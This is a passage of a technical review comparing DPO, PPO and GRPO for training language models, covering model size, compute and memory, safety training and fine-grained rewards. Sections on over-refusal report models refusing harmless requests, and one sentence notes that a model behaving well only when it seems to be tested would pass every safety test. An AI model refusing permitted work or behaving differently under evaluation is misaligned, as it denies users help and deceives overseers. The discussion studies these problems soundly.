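The best-known evidence that DPO suits small models is the film-review experiment from 2023, in which DPO beat PPO with GPT-2 large. But Shi and colleagues found that either method could win with the same model, depending on whether they weakened the language model or the reward model, so the language model's size can't have determined which method won.

Other recent work at this scale tests only some of the methods the rule covers. *SPPO* compares PPO with GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters but leaves out DPO, and Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO.

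Two student course projects from 2025 trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but they are weak evidence. Both used little compute, and neither included PPO. In one, GRPO slightly outperformed DPO, but the reward model used to train GRPO also judged the answers, which favours GRPO. In the other, RLOO made the model worse than it was after SFT, while DPO improved it slightly. The students suspected that RLOO was poorly tuned.

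Very small models are hard to score. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, rank the nine shared settings at each size. The two rankings had correlations of at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. A gap of a few points between DPO and a rival at 0.6 billion could easily reverse with a different judge.

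### Small budgets and small reward models

Published work would link DPO with small models even if size had no effect on which method works better. A team with few GPUs tends to train a small model and to avoid PPO, which keeps more models in memory and has more settings to tune. If the team does try PPO, it can do fewer trial runs, and PPO does badly when its settings are wrong. The poor PPO results on small models would then come from limited compute rather than model size.

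The effect of reward model size can similarly be confused with the effect of language model size, because a team that trains a small language model often trains a reward model of the same size, although the two sizes can be chosen independently. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest language model, while Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a reward model larger than the language model.

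By the theory of Shi and colleagues, a limited language model should also favour PPO, while a limited reward model should favour DPO. A small language model is therefore a reason to choose DPO only if the reward model is the weaker of the two. The APPS result is a reason not to rely on the theory alone, since the tests there gave an almost perfect reward, yet PPO did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT.

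## Which method is better on a limited compute budget?

Meta and Ai2 both gave lower compute as a reason for choosing DPO, which lends some support to the advice to use it on a tight budget. But a tight budget can mean too little GPU memory to hold all the models, too few GPU-hours for training and trial runs, or too little money for human preference labels. DPO clearly saves memory. It is harder to say whether it gives a better model for the same number of GPU-hours, because most experimenters have given DPO and PPO the same labels but different amounts of compute.

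### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that the language model and the value model take up most of the memory used by PPO's four models. This is because training them requires gradients, optimiser state and the intermediate results of every layer. The reference model and the reward model are used only for inference, so they need little more memory than their weights.

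The paper gives formulas for how memory use grows, not figures in gigabytes, so this example assumes that every model has 7 billion parameters and every number takes 16 bits, or two bytes. It also assumes that the developer trains all the weights with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter, and that all the models stay in GPU memory throughout.

A frozen copy then takes 14 GB. A trained model takes 14 GB for its weights, 14 GB for the gradients and 28 GB for the averages, or 56 GB in total.

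| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Language model, value model | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO | Language model | Reference model, reward model | 84 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | Language model | Reference model | 70 GB |
| DPO | Language model | Reference model | 70 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Language model | None | 56 GB |

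PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, regardless of precision. Storing Adam's averages in 32 bits raises the memory for each model being trained to 84 GB and the totals to 196 GB for PPO and 98 GB for DPO.

DPO can train without keeping the reference model in memory because the answers in its dataset never change. Before training, the developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, save one log-probability for each answer, and then unload the model. PPO and GRPO can't do this because the language model writes new answers during training, and the reference model has to read each one.

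In the table, DPO's memory advantage is mostly over PPO. GRPO with a verifiable reward needs the same 70 GB as DPO, and developers who turn off the KL penalty, as many do for reasoning models, can also drop the reference model.

These totals leave out memory that depends on the batch. During training, all the methods store each layer's intermediate results for the batch. PPO and GRPO also need a cache while they generate answers, so that the model doesn't reprocess earlier tokens at every step. By the formula that Besta and colleagues use, a model with 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, typical of older 7-billion-parameter models, needs about 0.5 MB of cache per token. Generating 64 answers at once, each with 1,000 tokens including the prompt, takes about 34 GB. Many newer models need less because their attention heads share part of the cache.

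Developers with too little memory for PPO can store the frozen models at lower precision, move them to CPU memory when they are idle, or run them on separate machines. Training only low-rank adapters saves more memory, because the optimiser then needs almost none and the reference model is the same weights with the adapter switched off. With adapters, DPO would take little more than 14 GB in the example above, while PPO with separate reward and value models would take about 42 GB.

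The reward model can also be the largest model in a PPO run. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which raised the average benchmark score by 0.6 points. At 16-bit precision, the larger model's weights take up 140 GB, compared with 26 GB for the smaller one. The researchers tell developers with limited compute that the smaller model does almost as well.

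### Why generating answers is slow

PPO needs more memory, but that alone doesn't make a run longer. The methods also differ in arithmetic, which can be counted in units of one model reading one token. Besta and colleagues estimate that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, adds about two units. If all the models are the same size, PPO uses about ten units per answer token: one to write the token, three for the reference, reward and value models to read it, and six to update the language and value models. GRPO uses about six units, and DPO uses four, or three with stored reference probabilities.

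Each preference pair contains two answers, so DPO uses about eight units of arithmetic per token position for each pair, nearly as many as PPO uses for one answer to one prompt. The number of passes over the data matters too. When Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods, they trained with DPO for three passes over as many as 60,908 pairs. If all answers are equally long, that takes more than twice as much arithmetic as one pass of PPO over the same prompts, and still more than PPO if its total includes one pass to train the reward model. They nevertheless write that PPO requires significantly more compute than DPO.

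The difference comes largely from whether tokens are processed in sequence or in parallel. To write a 500-token answer, a model has to run 500 times in a row, because each token depends on the ones before it. DPO can process all 500 tokens in parallel because the text already exists. During generation, a GPU also has to fetch all the model's weights from memory to produce one token for each answer, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Writing many answers at once uses the GPU more efficiently but requires a larger cache.

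Besta and colleagues caution that generation isn't always the bottleneck in a run. A well-designed system can start scoring finished answers while the model is still writing the longer ones, but building one takes engineering work that a small team may not be able to do.

DPO avoids generating answers only if someone else has already done so. Public datasets such as UltraFeedback provide these answers for general chat. Developers who follow Tang and colleagues' findings and collect pairs from the model they are about to train have to generate two answers for each prompt, though only once. Iterative DPO generates new answers in every round, so it saves less compute.

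### The cost of trial runs

A published training time usually describes only the final run, but a developer also needs compute for the runs used to choose the settings. DPO needs these runs too. A study of DPO settings by Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,849 hours on H100 data-centre GPUs, including evaluation, though it covered far more model sizes and settings than one developer would need.

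PPO has all of DPO's main settings except those specific to DPO's loss, and it adds others, including how to train the reward and value models, how many answers to sample at once, and how many updates to make from each batch. A poor choice can ruin a run, as Xu and colleagues found when basic PPO more than halved their model's score on programming problems. If a budget covers only one or two runs, the typical result of an untuned run matters more than either method's best result.

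Suppose a DPO run takes 10 GPU-hours and a PPO run takes 40, including the reward model. These figures are invented because measured hours for both methods on the same task are scarce. With 120 GPU-hours, a developer could try twelve DPO settings or three PPO settings. A comparison that gives each method twelve trials would use four times as much compute for PPO.

### Equal labels, unequal compute

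Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points when both methods used the same labelled pairs. They didn't measure how much compute either method used, so this result doesn't show whether PPO would still lead with the same GPU-hours.

At equal compute, PPO's lead over DPO would probably be smaller, because a developer using DPO could spend the hours saved trying more settings or generating a round of new answers from the current model. This is consistent with Ai2's experience with Tülu 3, where PPO with an untuned reward model scored slightly lower than DPO while using considerably more compute.

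A team with plenty of GPUs but only a few thousand labels has a reason to consider PPO. In the GPT-2 experiment by Shi and colleagues, a reward model's advantage over DPO's implied reward grew as the number of preference pairs fell. A reward model also lets the team train on extra prompts without paying for more comparisons.

The quality of the labels may matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to compare preference datasets, a model trained on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer scored 58.0, and one trained on 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF scored 58.1. The HelpSteer dataset was 17 times smaller, but each pair took more labelling work because people rated the answers on several qualities separately. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so labelling may not explain the whole result.

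A team can also use a reward model without further training the language model. When Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the average score on benchmarks that call for long answers rose by 5.8 points with the small UltraFeedback reward model and by 10.3 with the 70-billion-parameter one. This method avoids the compute and risk of PPO training, but generating every later answer takes about 16 times as much compute. It may suit a research group that needs a few thousand good answers, but would be expensive for a service with many users.

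### An experiment with a fixed number of scores

The best method can change with the size of the budget even when the loss stays the same. Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, tested this on Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The budget limited how many times they could score a structure. In biology, a score may require a laboratory test or a simulation that takes days of GPU time, so it is comparable to a human label.

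One study compared offline and online DPO on calmodulin, a protein with 144 amino acids in the structure used. The offline version generated all the structures at the start, paired those that scored above the median with those that scored below it, and trained until the results stopped improving. The online version divided the same total number of scores between rounds. In each round, the current model generated structures, a program scored and paired them, and the model trained on the pairs once.

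The score was the TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the known one. The program first rotates and shifts the prediction to fit the known structure as well as possible. It then computes

$$\text{TM-score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + (d_i/C)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of amino acids in the known structure, $d_i$ is the distance between the two positions of amino acid $i$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the protein's length. For calmodulin, $C$ is about 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). An amino acid in exactly the right place contributes 1 to the sum, one that is 4.5 ångströms away contributes 0.5, and one twice as far away contributes 0.2. A perfect match scores 1, a score above 0.5 usually means the two structures have the same overall shape, and unrelated structures score below 0.2.

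With 100 scored structures, online and offline DPO performed almost equally. With 500, online DPO was well ahead. With 1,000, it reached an average TM-score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The extra scores barely helped offline DPO because they covered only structures the starting model could already produce.

The study matched the number of scores but not the compute, and the offline version used more. At 1,000 scores, an offline run took 21 hours and 57 minutes on an H100, while an online run took 1 hour and 31 minutes. At 100 scores, offline runs took 18 minutes and online runs took 11. The offline version was probably slower because it kept training on its fixed data until convergence. A shortage of compute therefore can't explain its lower scores, and methods that don't generate new samples during training don't always use less compute.

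Neither offline nor online DPO was a good use of a very small budget. Simply generating structures and keeping the best tenth gave an average score of about 0.60 at every budget. Offline DPO never reached that score, and online DPO beat it only with larger budgets. A method that searches the model's inputs without changing its weights reached about 0.81. Kalisz and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with DPO only when the budget is large, although they note that a fine-tuned model can produce further good samples with little compute.

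The experiment is only a loose guide to language models. It covers one protein and a diffusion model, which generates a structure by gradually removing noise, so DPO had to use an approximation in place of exact probabilities. The model was also trained and tested on the same protein, whereas a chatbot has to apply what it learns to new questions. The online version reset its reference model in every round, which gave it more freedom to move away from the starting model. The study did not test PPO, but its main result agrees with what Tang and colleagues found for language models.

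### When PPO is the cheaper kind of reinforcement learning

For tasks with a verifiable reward, GRPO seems to need less compute and memory than PPO because it has no value model to train or store. But it scores every token in an answer by the same final result. A value model can extract more information from each answer, which may justify the extra compute and memory when answers take a lot of compute to generate.

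*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks in a computer terminal. The model issued one command per turn for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests checked the final state of the computer. Both methods made 200 updates with the same update rule, which differed slightly from PPO's usual clip. The researchers varied the number of attempts in each batch and tried two versions of PPO, one of which relied more on the value model's predictions. The table gives the average score on two test sets, on which the model scored 18.0% before training.

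| Attempts per batch | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on the value model | PPO, less reliance on the value model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO with 128 attempts per batch did about as well as GRPO with 512, and it used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 attempts per batch, all three were level, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute than PPO. On shorter mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO also led when batches were small, and GRPO caught up as they grew. Xu and colleagues had recommended large batches for PPO, and PPO improved with larger batches here, but GRPO depended on them more.

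Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an update points in the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest. They measure this with a cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an update that points in an unrelated direction. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise from sampling and $c$ is the closest match that an unlimited batch could give. A value model reduces the noise, but its errors can also tilt the update in the wrong direction, which lowers $c$.

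Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, the cosines are about 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. They are equal at 1,500 attempts, and with 10,000 they are about 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. Larger batches reduce noise but can't correct a systematic error in the value model. The formula closely fitted measurements on two simulated control tasks, where the researchers could estimate the true direction accurately. The researchers didn't take the same measurements for the terminal agents.

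The estimate of 91 GPU-hours leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for training the value model in advance, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer training a single model would need all of those hours, bringing the total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. Wei and colleagues didn't time whole runs. They estimated the hours an efficient system would need, and left out the processors that ran the terminal sessions. Including those would favour PPO, because it needed a quarter as many attempts.

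Other limits are more serious. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the gaps. The value model also had access to the hidden tests and the correct final state, which a developer may not have for every task. In the mathematics experiment, a value model without this information gave almost the same accuracy, but the study didn't repeat this check for the terminal tasks. GRPO made 16 attempts at each task, so a batch of 128 attempts covered only eight tasks, while PPO's covered 128. GRPO might have done better at that batch size with fewer attempts per task.

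Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours in the study's terminal runs, which suggests how much compute DPO could save on agent tasks. The study doesn't include DPO, and its results don't carry over to chat training, where preference pairs already exist. For a new set of agent tasks, no preference pairs exist until a model has attempted them, so iterative DPO would also need compute for generation. A developer could instead collect one set of attempts and reuse it for several passes of offline DPO. That would take less compute, but the model would never learn from the better attempts it became able to make during training.

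## Is PPO better for safety training?

The rule of thumb is that PPO is worth its extra compute when a harmful answer could do serious damage. A plausible reason is that a reward model can penalize harmful answers that appear during PPO training even if nobody thought to put them in the dataset.

Safety training has conflicting aims. The model should decline harmful requests, stay useful on everything else, and answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A safety rate measures only the first of these.

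### Safety and helpfulness on SafeRLHF

The claim that PPO is better for safety rests largely on experiments by Xu and colleagues with SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. For each pair of answers to a question, the experts recorded which was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. Xu and colleagues put safety before helpfulness when they merged these labels.

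The dataset's developers also released two evaluation models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. Xu and colleagues used them only for testing. They report helpfulness relative to Beaver, a chat model from the same developers with a safety rate of 89.6%, so a score of 0 means as helpful as Beaver. Lower harm scores are better. All the models below are versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

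| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after more SFT, on SafeRLHF's safe answers | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two safe answers either | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
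| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after more SFT, on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor first result to a distribution shift between the Alpaca answers and the SafeRLHF pairs. Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe answers before running DPO on the same pairs raised the safety rate by 16 points. Removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it by another 24 points. Iterative DPO, with a learned reward model labelling the new answers, reached a safety rate of 99.7% in only two rounds.

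PPO needed none of this preparation. It was just as safe when it started from the mismatched model as from the better one, which matters to a developer who doesn't know how well the data fit the model. But iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate on Llama 2 and slightly beat it on the original Llama, by 100.0% to 98.6%. On safety alone, the experiment gives no reason to prefer PPO over DPO trained on fresh answers.

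The remaining difference was in helpfulness, where iterative DPO scored −2.96 and PPO scored 1.69. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one between Beaver and the SFT model that Xu and colleagues list with these results, which scored −2.12. Iterative DPO therefore made the model safe but no more helpful. Its helpfulness stayed near −3 in all four rounds, so more rounds probably wouldn't have raised it. Xu and colleagues don't explain why helpfulness didn't improve.

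These scores come from evaluation models that probably share the blind spots of the dataset they accompany. The tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions.

### When filtering hurt PPO

Xu and colleagues also trained PPO on the filtered data, and the results make the comparison with DPO less clear. The DPO runs compared here started from the model fine-tuned on safe answers, while the PPO run on all pairs started from the Alpaca model.

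| Pairs used | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety rate | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Without pairs of two safe answers either | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO was safer and more helpful than DPO in the top two rows. In the bottom row, DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful, and its harm score was also better (−6.82 against PPO's −4.51). Every remaining pair compared a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the data didn't teach the reward model to value helpfulness. The reward model always treated refusals as safe, and the PPO model often declined to answer. Plain DPO was trained on the same one-sided data but shifted less toward refusing.

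PPO's advantage on SafeRLHF therefore depends on a reward model that has learned both helpfulness and safety. If the reward model has learned only one, PPO's thorough optimization becomes a drawback because it can reduce the other. A developer can limit this risk by training separate rewards for the two or by writing explicit rules, but these changes to the reward design don't justify using PPO with an ordinary reward model.

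### A safety lead that comes from one dataset

In the comparison on equal data by Ivison and colleagues, PPO's average lead over DPO on safety was 2.3 points. The safety score is the average of two benchmarks. ToxiGen has prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic responses. XSTest has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that look similar, and GPT-4 decides which of them the model refused. Its score is

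$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of refusals that were justified and $R$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refused. A model that refused all 450 would have $R = 1$ but $P = 200/450$, for a score of only 0.62. Unlike the SafeRLHF safety rate, this measure penalises needless refusals.

The SFT model scored 91.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
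| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

Without the Chatbot Arena data, DPO leads by 0.2 points. DPO is also slightly ahead on HH-RLHF, which includes comparisons made specifically for harmlessness.

On the Chatbot Arena data, both methods made the model much less safe. Ivison and colleagues suspect this is because the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. PPO reduced safety less than DPO did, which is useful to developers who have to train on data of doubtful quality. But this doesn't show that PPO teaches safety better, because the comparison used a single run of each method on data poorly suited to safety training.

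The scores on the other datasets barely changed, partly because they had little room to improve. The SFT model scored 85.3 on XSTest, so about 98% of its ToxiGen outputs must have been non-toxic. With Llama 3 8B, the score was 92.8 after SFT, 91.7 after DPO, and 91.4 or 91.8 after PPO, depending on the reward model.

Using a reward model doesn't guarantee safety either. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored the safer answer higher in only 52.2% of RewardBench's safety pairs, where chance is 50%. Training on the mixture of six datasets raised this to 85.9%. Yet when Ivison and colleagues used that model to choose the best of 16 answers, the XSTest score rose only from 85.3 to 86.2.

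### How DPO can make a model less safe

DPO tends to make the chosen answer less probable, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. This matters more for safety than for chat because the lost probability can go to answers that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

The first demonstration used one-word answers. Each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

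A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how emphatic: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of the difference between them, (−0.2, −1). Multiplying each word's numbers by that direction and adding them up gives the change in its score:

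- "No" changes by −0.2.
- "Never" changes by −1.24.
- "Yes" changes by +0.2.

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" began with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, ten steps of this size would leave "No" at about 0.13 and "Yes" at about 0.87. Real training also adjusts the words' own numbers, which pushes "No" back up, so the effect is not always this strong.

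Longer answers behave similarly. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how alike two answers look to the model,

$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w) \cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w) \rVert^2,$$

where $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of answer $y$. A higher score means more similar answers. When they trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the groups with higher scores lost more of the chosen answers' probability, and in the groups with the lowest scores the chosen answers became more likely. Counting how many words the two answers had in common didn't predict the loss.

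In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two fairly safe chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The drop on new requests was similar.

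The pairs came from the model being trained, so fresh samples don't protect against this failure, but better-chosen pairs do. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Most of the discarded pairs held two refusals or two compliant answers. Adding a loss term to keep the chosen answers probable also stopped the drop, but it raised the refusal rate less.

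This may be partly why filtering helped DPO so much on SafeRLHF. Removing pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers left the pairs whose answers differ most clearly, and raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8%. It also made the model less helpful, because the discarded pairs of safe answers were the ones that trained helpfulness.

These experiments did not include PPO. A model trained with PPO would probably be less likely to drift into complying with unsafe requests, because it would generate compliant answers during training if it began to do so, and a sound reward model would give them low scores. Iterative DPO can make the same correction, but only in its next round.

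### Which pairs teach safety

Developers often use a stronger model to write the chosen answers. This can work well for general skills, but it seems to work badly for safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, varying only where the answers came from. They measured how often each model gave fully harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

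The safest models were trained only on their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and the worst. Choosing from a pool of several models' answers gave worse results, and pairing the model's own rejected answer with a stronger model's answer or a human-approved one gave the worst. These choices made almost no difference on five general benchmarks. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.56 to 0.58, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the safety problem.

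Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to writing style. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, a simple classifier could easily tell them from the rejected ones, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The model had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, and after that it could learn little about safety from the pairs.

Razin and colleagues found problems when the two answers in a pair were too similar, and Wang and colleagues found problems when the answers differed in ways unrelated to safety. Both findings suggest using pairs that differ in safety and little else. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though, because Razin and colleagues also got good results with human-labelled answers from a mixture of other models.

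The opening of an answer seems to matter most for safety. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports that plain DPO on SafeRLHF data gave safety rates of 45.2% for Mistral 7B and 78.3% for Llama 3 8B. Weighting the early part of each answer more heavily in DPO raised Mistral's rate to 82.1%. A refusal and a compliant answer usually diverge within a few words, so a loss spread over hundreds of tokens may do little to change whether the model refuses.

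*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that three attempts to safety-train a small Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO all failed. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The metrics measured which of two finished answers the model assigned a higher probability, not how it would begin its own answer. The test was small, and a model that refuses 17% of such requests would refuse none of the 16 about one time in twenty. Even a 17% refusal rate would be poor, though.

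### Refusing too much

DPO can also make a model refuse too often. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO made an already safe model safer, but its accuracy on harmless requests that look risky fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. A different way of selecting the preference pairs produced a safety score of 100% and an accuracy of 51.82%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that models trained with every method it tested, including plain DPO, refused many difficult but harmless requests.

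DPO can also reduce over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused too many harmless requests in Hausa after SFT. DPO cut the rate of false refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request. But the refusals got worse, and judges rated 94% to 95% of them as low quality. SFT had improved the Hausa in the model's refusals, and DPO then taught it when to refuse. A preference pair only ranks a refusal above compliance, so the loss doesn't reward writing the refusal well.

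PPO doesn't solve the problem either, as the blanket refusals on filtered SafeRLHF data showed. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one model towards a quality such as helpfulness and another away from it, then adds the difference between their weights to a chat model in whatever amount the developer wants. Vectors made with PPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than those made with DPO, but they again tended to make the model over-cautious.

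PPO's vectors were also less repeatable. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO, where 1 means that the runs changed the weights in the same direction. Two PPO models can behave alike even if training changed their weights differently, so the low similarity doesn't prove that PPO models behave unpredictably. But it does make a safety check on one PPO model weaker evidence about the next one.

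### A direct comparison on mixed data

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and PPO with two other preference methods, KTO and ORPO. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B, then trained it on a mixture of about 9,700 general preference pairs and 10,800 safety pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same mixture.

Each safety pair contained a safe answer and an unsafe one, the kind of pair that worked best for DPO on SafeRLHF. The general pairs provided the helpfulness training data that Xu and colleagues had lost by filtering. The safety score combined measures of harmful answers and needless refusals with a broader rating of harmlessness. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgements.

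DPO and PPO were both safer than the other two methods, and they also generalized better to safety questions from datasets not used in training. PPO was best at combining short answers with refusals that suggest an acceptable alternative. This is a milder version of the SafeRLHF result, with similar safety and a small advantage for PPO in usefulness. The base model dates from early 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a recent one.

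### What the tests leave out

None of these tests can measure rare, severe failures well. If a model gives no harmful answers in $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Janiak and colleagues used 4,165 harmful prompts, so even a model with a perfect score could fail on as many as about seven in 10,000 harmful requests, or 700 in a million. The gap between 99.5% and 99.9% on SafeRLHF is also too small to separate PPO from iterative DPO, because the scores come from single runs.

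The tests also measure only what a model writes in reply to a prompt, so a model that had learned to behave well when it appeared to be under test would pass them all. Liu and colleagues describe research suggesting that DPO teaches a model to suppress harmful behaviour learned in pretraining rather than removing it, which may help explain why people can sometimes get around safety training. PPO adjusts the same pretrained weights under a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to remove more of this behaviour.

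Agents raise a further problem because they take many actions in a row, and an early mistake can affect the later ones. If each action were safe 99.5% of the time and failures were independent, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 39% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and a safety rate measured on single answers may not carry over to actions. Xu, Ivison, Janiak and their colleagues all tested models on written answers, so their results don't show which method makes a safer agent.

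## Does PPO allow finer control over the reward?

PPO can maximise any score that a program can compute for an answer, so the developer decides what the score measures. DPO trains on preference pairs, which record only which of two answers was preferred. PPO therefore does allow finer control over the reward, which is the basis for the advice to choose it for fine-grained rewards. However, few experiments have tested whether this control produces better models than DPO does. GRPO and RLOO also accept any score, so the control isn't unique to PPO.

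### Separate scores for separate faults

A person who compares two long answers may have to weigh a wrong date in one against a missing point in the other, and the label keeps only the verdict. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faults themselves. They then trained three reward models on these marks: one scores each part of a sentence for relevance, one scores each sentence for factual accuracy, and one scores the whole answer for completeness. PPO's reward for token $t$ is

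$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. $T_j^k$ is the segment's last token, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The model answers that it takes longer, which is false, and then explains correctly that water boils at a lower temperature there. The reward weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The first sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, the second gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model gives the answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't separate the true sentence from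 the false one.

A second experiment isolates the benefit of telling the model where a fault lies. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a public toxicity classifier, $P$, supplied the reward. In one PPO run the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, each sentence earned the amount by which it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. The intermediate scores cancel when added up:

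$$\sum_j \big[P(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \dots y_j)\big] = P(\text{empty text}) - P(y).$$

Both runs optimised the same objective, apart from a constant and any discounting of later rewards, and differed only in when the feedback arrived. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the worst toxicity score across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level one. The sentence-level reward also produced more fluent text. The results are averages over three runs, so they are good evidence that a localised reward helps PPO, at least for a small model writing up to 48 tokens.

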